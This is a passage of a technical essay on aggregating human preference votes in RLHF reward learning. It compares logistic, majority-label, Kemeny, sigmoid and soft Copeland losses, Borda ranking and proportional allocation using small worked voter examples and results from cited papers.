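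Reward models also generalise across prompts. Suppose a thousand similar prompts each have a short answer, an explained answer and a rambling answer, with one label per pair. The short answer beats the explained one in about 600 of the thousand labels comparing them. A model that scores these answers by their style must fit all the labels with the same three rewards. Pooled across prompts, the labels reproduce the 3–2 votes of the test electorate, so training with the logistic loss ranks the explained answer first. The result of Xiao and colleagues holds only if the model can fit each prompt separately.

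For pairs with several labels, they propose applying the logistic loss to the majority label, a method they call Copeland RLHF. They prove that it satisfies Pareto optimality, PMC and Condorcet consistency when rankings are complete and rewards are free. They concede that standard RLHF passes the majority tests in practice for "largely incidental" reasons of cost, and that their modified loss needs many more labellers.

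The number of raters needed per pair depends on how evenly people are split. If 60% of people prefer a, the majority of five random raters agrees with them only 68% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 65 raters, or about 6,800 if only 51% prefer a. With fewer raters, the sample majority is wrong more often, but the majority label still records it as certain.

### Counting disagreements

The second remedy keeps all the votes but uses the 0–1 loss, which is 1 if the output orders a pair differently from the voter and 0 otherwise, whatever the margin. The total loss is the number of these disagreements across all voters and pairs. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that minimizes this total. The table applies Kemeny's rule to the test electorate's five voters.

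| Ranking | Disagreements on a–b | on a–c | on b–c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| b, a, c | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| b, c, a | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Any ranking disagrees with at least the minority on each pair. A majority ranking disagrees only with the minority, so no other ranking has less total disagreement. The same holds for linear rewards if some weights produce the majority ranking. In the formula that Ge and colleagues print, equal rewards count as agreement. Giving every response the same reward would therefore bring the total to zero, so the rule has to choose among strict rankings.

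Ge and colleagues show that Kemeny's rule loses Pareto optimality when it must choose a ranking that linear rewards can produce. Contradicting a unanimous preference adds one disagreement per voter, but the total can still fall if the features then allow a better fit on several other pairs. An and colleagues list the linear version as Pareto optimal in their comparison table, which contradicts this result. Finding the best ranking is also NP-hard in general, and the 0–1 loss has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient training cannot use it directly.

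A smooth substitute is the sigmoid loss,

f(m) = 1/(1 + e^(m/τ)),

which falls from 1 to 0 as the margin grows. A smaller temperature τ makes the step steeper. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, use it to rank AI agents from their results on tasks and games. An and colleagues use the same function under the name soft Kemeny loss.

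With free and unlimited rewards, the sigmoid loss leads to Kemeny's ranking at every temperature. The loss on a comparison is the probability that a random ranking from the Plackett–Luce model with worths e^(r/τ) disagrees with that comparison, so the total loss is the expected number of disagreements with the voters. This expected number cannot be lower than the number for the best single ranking, but it approaches that number as the rewards spread apart in the best order.

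An and colleagues prove convergence to Kemeny's rule only as τ goes to zero. Their theorem also covers restricted models, which converge to the best ranking they can produce. The theorem assumes that minimisers exist, but none exists when the majority is consistent and rewards are unlimited, because the loss keeps falling as the rewards spread apart.

Lanctot and colleagues keep ratings within a fixed range and state in their Theorem 1 that a response that beats every other by a majority gets the top rating. Raising that response's rating lowers the net loss on each of its pairs, so the loss is lowest when that rating is the highest allowed. In their example with five votes, C beats A and B by 3–2 each, and A beats B by 4–1. A and C have six wins each, so the logistic loss gives them equal ratings, while the sigmoid loss gives C the top rating.

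Another response can share the top rating if the range is narrow. In the standard case of the test electorate, a and b tie at the top when the range is less than about 2.9τ wide, and a is strictly ahead when it is wider.

On 865 sets of votes from PrefLib, a public archive of rankings, the average distance between the sigmoid ranking and Kemeny's ranking ranged from 0 to 0.043, depending on the variant and data. A distance of 0.043 means about 4% of pairs are in a different order, or roughly two of the 45 pairs among ten responses. In simulated noisy tournaments, the method was the most accurate of those tested when at least 59% of the data was missing. It also best approximated the optimal ranking on held-out data from 31,049 games of Diplomacy with 52,958 players. Each agent had its own free rating in these tests, so they are good evidence for the tabular case but very limited evidence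 about reward models.

### Where gradient training can stall

The sigmoid loss is not convex. For τ = 1, its push on a comparison is largest at a margin of zero, where it is 0.25. It falls to 0.045 when the comparison is wrong by 3 and to about 0.00005 when it is wrong by 10, while the logistic push on such comparisons is close to 1. A response that starts far too low may therefore stay there under the sigmoid loss, even though moving it to the top would make the loss much lower.

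Starting from equal rewards avoids that trap, but majority reversals can still occur during training. The first step produces the Borda order, as it does for the other pairwise losses. On the test electorate, if each reward moves in small steps along its own slope, response b initially leads a by up to about 0.24τ, and a catches up only once c has fallen about 2.7τ behind.

In direct policy training with β = 0.1 and τ = 1, a margin of 2.7 requires changing the odds between two responses by a factor of e²⁷, or about 500 billion, relative to the reference model. Training would normally stop long before that, with b still ahead. With τ = 0.1 the factor is only about 15, but the flat region begins at much smaller errors.

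### The soft Copeland loss

The second loss of An and colleagues is meant to imitate Copeland's rule. With their constant β renamed κ, to keep it apart from the β of policy training, it is

f(m) = −tanh(κ · (σ(m/τ) − 1/2)) + (λ/2) · m²,

where σ is the logistic curve. The first term levels off at both ends, so very large margins gain nothing. The second term, with a small weight λ, keeps the best margins finite.

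Their Theorem 1 proves that, for a single pair, the best margin favours whichever response the majority prefers, which is also true of the logistic loss. Theorem 2 takes a fixed reward function and counts, for each response, how many others have lower rewards minus how many have higher ones. The soft score approaches this count as the smoothing vanishes, but the count depends on the order of the given rewards, not on the votes. Neither theorem shows that minimising the loss over several responses produces the Copeland ranking.

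In general it does not. If a share p of voters prefers a to b, the first term adds −(2p − 1) · tanh(…) to the pair's average loss. So a 5–0 vote has five times the weight of a 3–2 vote, while Copeland's rule counts them equally. As κ grows and λ shrinks, the total loss approaches the number of disagreements, up to scale and a constant, so the limit is Kemeny's rule.

The two rules differ when majorities form a cycle. Suppose one voter ranks a > b > c > d, two rank d > a > b > c, and two rank b > c > d > a. Response a beats b and c by 3–2 each and loses to d by 4–1. Response d loses to b and c by 3–2 each. Copeland's rule puts a above d because a has two wins and d has one. But any ranking with a above d contradicts the 4–1 vote, which has a net size of 3. The ranking d > a > b > c contradicts only the two 3–2 votes against d, which have a combined net size of 2. The soft Copeland loss therefore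 puts d above a in its limit.

Papers disagree about how common such cycles are. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits Kaizhao Liu and colleagues with proving that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. Xiao and colleagues, whose paper shares authors with Liu's, describe the result as showing that, with only three annotators, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Adding annotators is not enough by itself, because with three responses and uniformly random rankings, the probability of a majority cycle levels off at about 9%.

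On the test electorate, where the majorities are consistent, the ranking depends on λ. If λ is large, the margins stay small, the first term is nearly linear, and the loss behaves like the squared loss, which gives the Borda ranking. For τ = 1 and κ = 4, b comes first when λ is above about 0.37, and a comes first below that.

An and colleagues tested the logistic, soft Copeland and soft Kemeny losses on synthetic votes over five, seven and nine responses, each with its own free reward. They generated votes from clear, very clear and nearly tied utilities and from cyclic preferences, and varied τ, κ and λ. They measured how often each loss chose the Copeland winner and how far its ranking was from the Kemeny ranking. In a second experiment, each comparison came from one of several hidden groups with different utilities.

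They report that soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable. They also report that soft Kemeny always chose the Condorcet winner in the hidden-group experiment, while the logistic loss often missed it. They plot the results as curves and give no values in the text.

The logistic loss reportedly stayed far from Kemeny's ranking in every setting, including the one with clear utilities. The result in that setting is hard to explain, because the Borda order, the majority order and Kemeny's ranking all coincide there if, as is usual, the chance of winning rises with the difference in utility. Sampling noise or unfinished training may have caused the gap, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the loss.

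### Should a narrow majority win?

PMC requires the output to follow a majority of 51% as strictly as one of 99%. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, object to this kind of sensitivity. In their example, two responses are almost tied, and a tiny shift in opinion makes an unregularised policy switch from always producing one to always producing the other. They criticise standard RLHF for this too, but majority labels make the problem worse. With a 51–49 vote, β = 0.1 and a neutral reference model, the ordinary logistic loss gives the preferred response a probability of about 60%. With a majority label, the probability is 100%, because the vote now looks unanimous.

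The Borda ranking also has merits. Kim and colleagues describe the Borda winner as the response most broadly favoured across all voters. In the test electorate, everyone ranks b first or second, and two of the five voters rank a last. A developer who wants one answer that few people dislike could reasonably choose b. An and Du similarly describe Borda-like training as favouring broad second-choice acceptability.

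They also warn that it is open to clone effects, where near-copies of a response can change the winner. In the test electorate, such additions change the winner twice, although nobody changes their mind about a and b. With only a and b, a wins 3–2. Adding c, which everyone considers worse than b, gives b the higher Borda score. If we then add d, a slightly worse version of a, the majority ranks a, d, b, c and the minority b, c, a, d. The Borda points are 11 for a, 9 for b, 6 for d and 4 for c, so a is first again. Kemeny's and Copeland's rules keep a first throughout because it still beats each of the others by majority.

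This weakens the case for Borda in preference training, where a model generates the responses and near-copies are common. Broad acceptability is a sensible aim, but the Borda score measures it only relative to the responses in the data.

A third option is to divide probability among the responses instead of choosing a single winner. Xiao and colleagues argue that if three voters prefer one response and two prefer another, always producing the first ignores the minority, and a 60–40 split would be fairer. Kim and colleagues similarly want each response's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. In the test electorate, this gives 60% to a, 40% to b and nothing to c. This order matches the majority's, so proportional fairness does not justify the logistic loss putting b first.

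Pairwise comparisons do not contain enough information to reach this target exactly. If half the voters rank a, b, c and half rank c, b, a, every pair is tied. The same is true if half rank b, a, c and half rank c, a, b. Response b is nobody's first choice in the first electorate but is the first choice of half the voters in the second. The pooled pairs are identical, so no loss fitted to them can distinguish the two electorates. Xiao and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the shares from how often labellers rank each response first.
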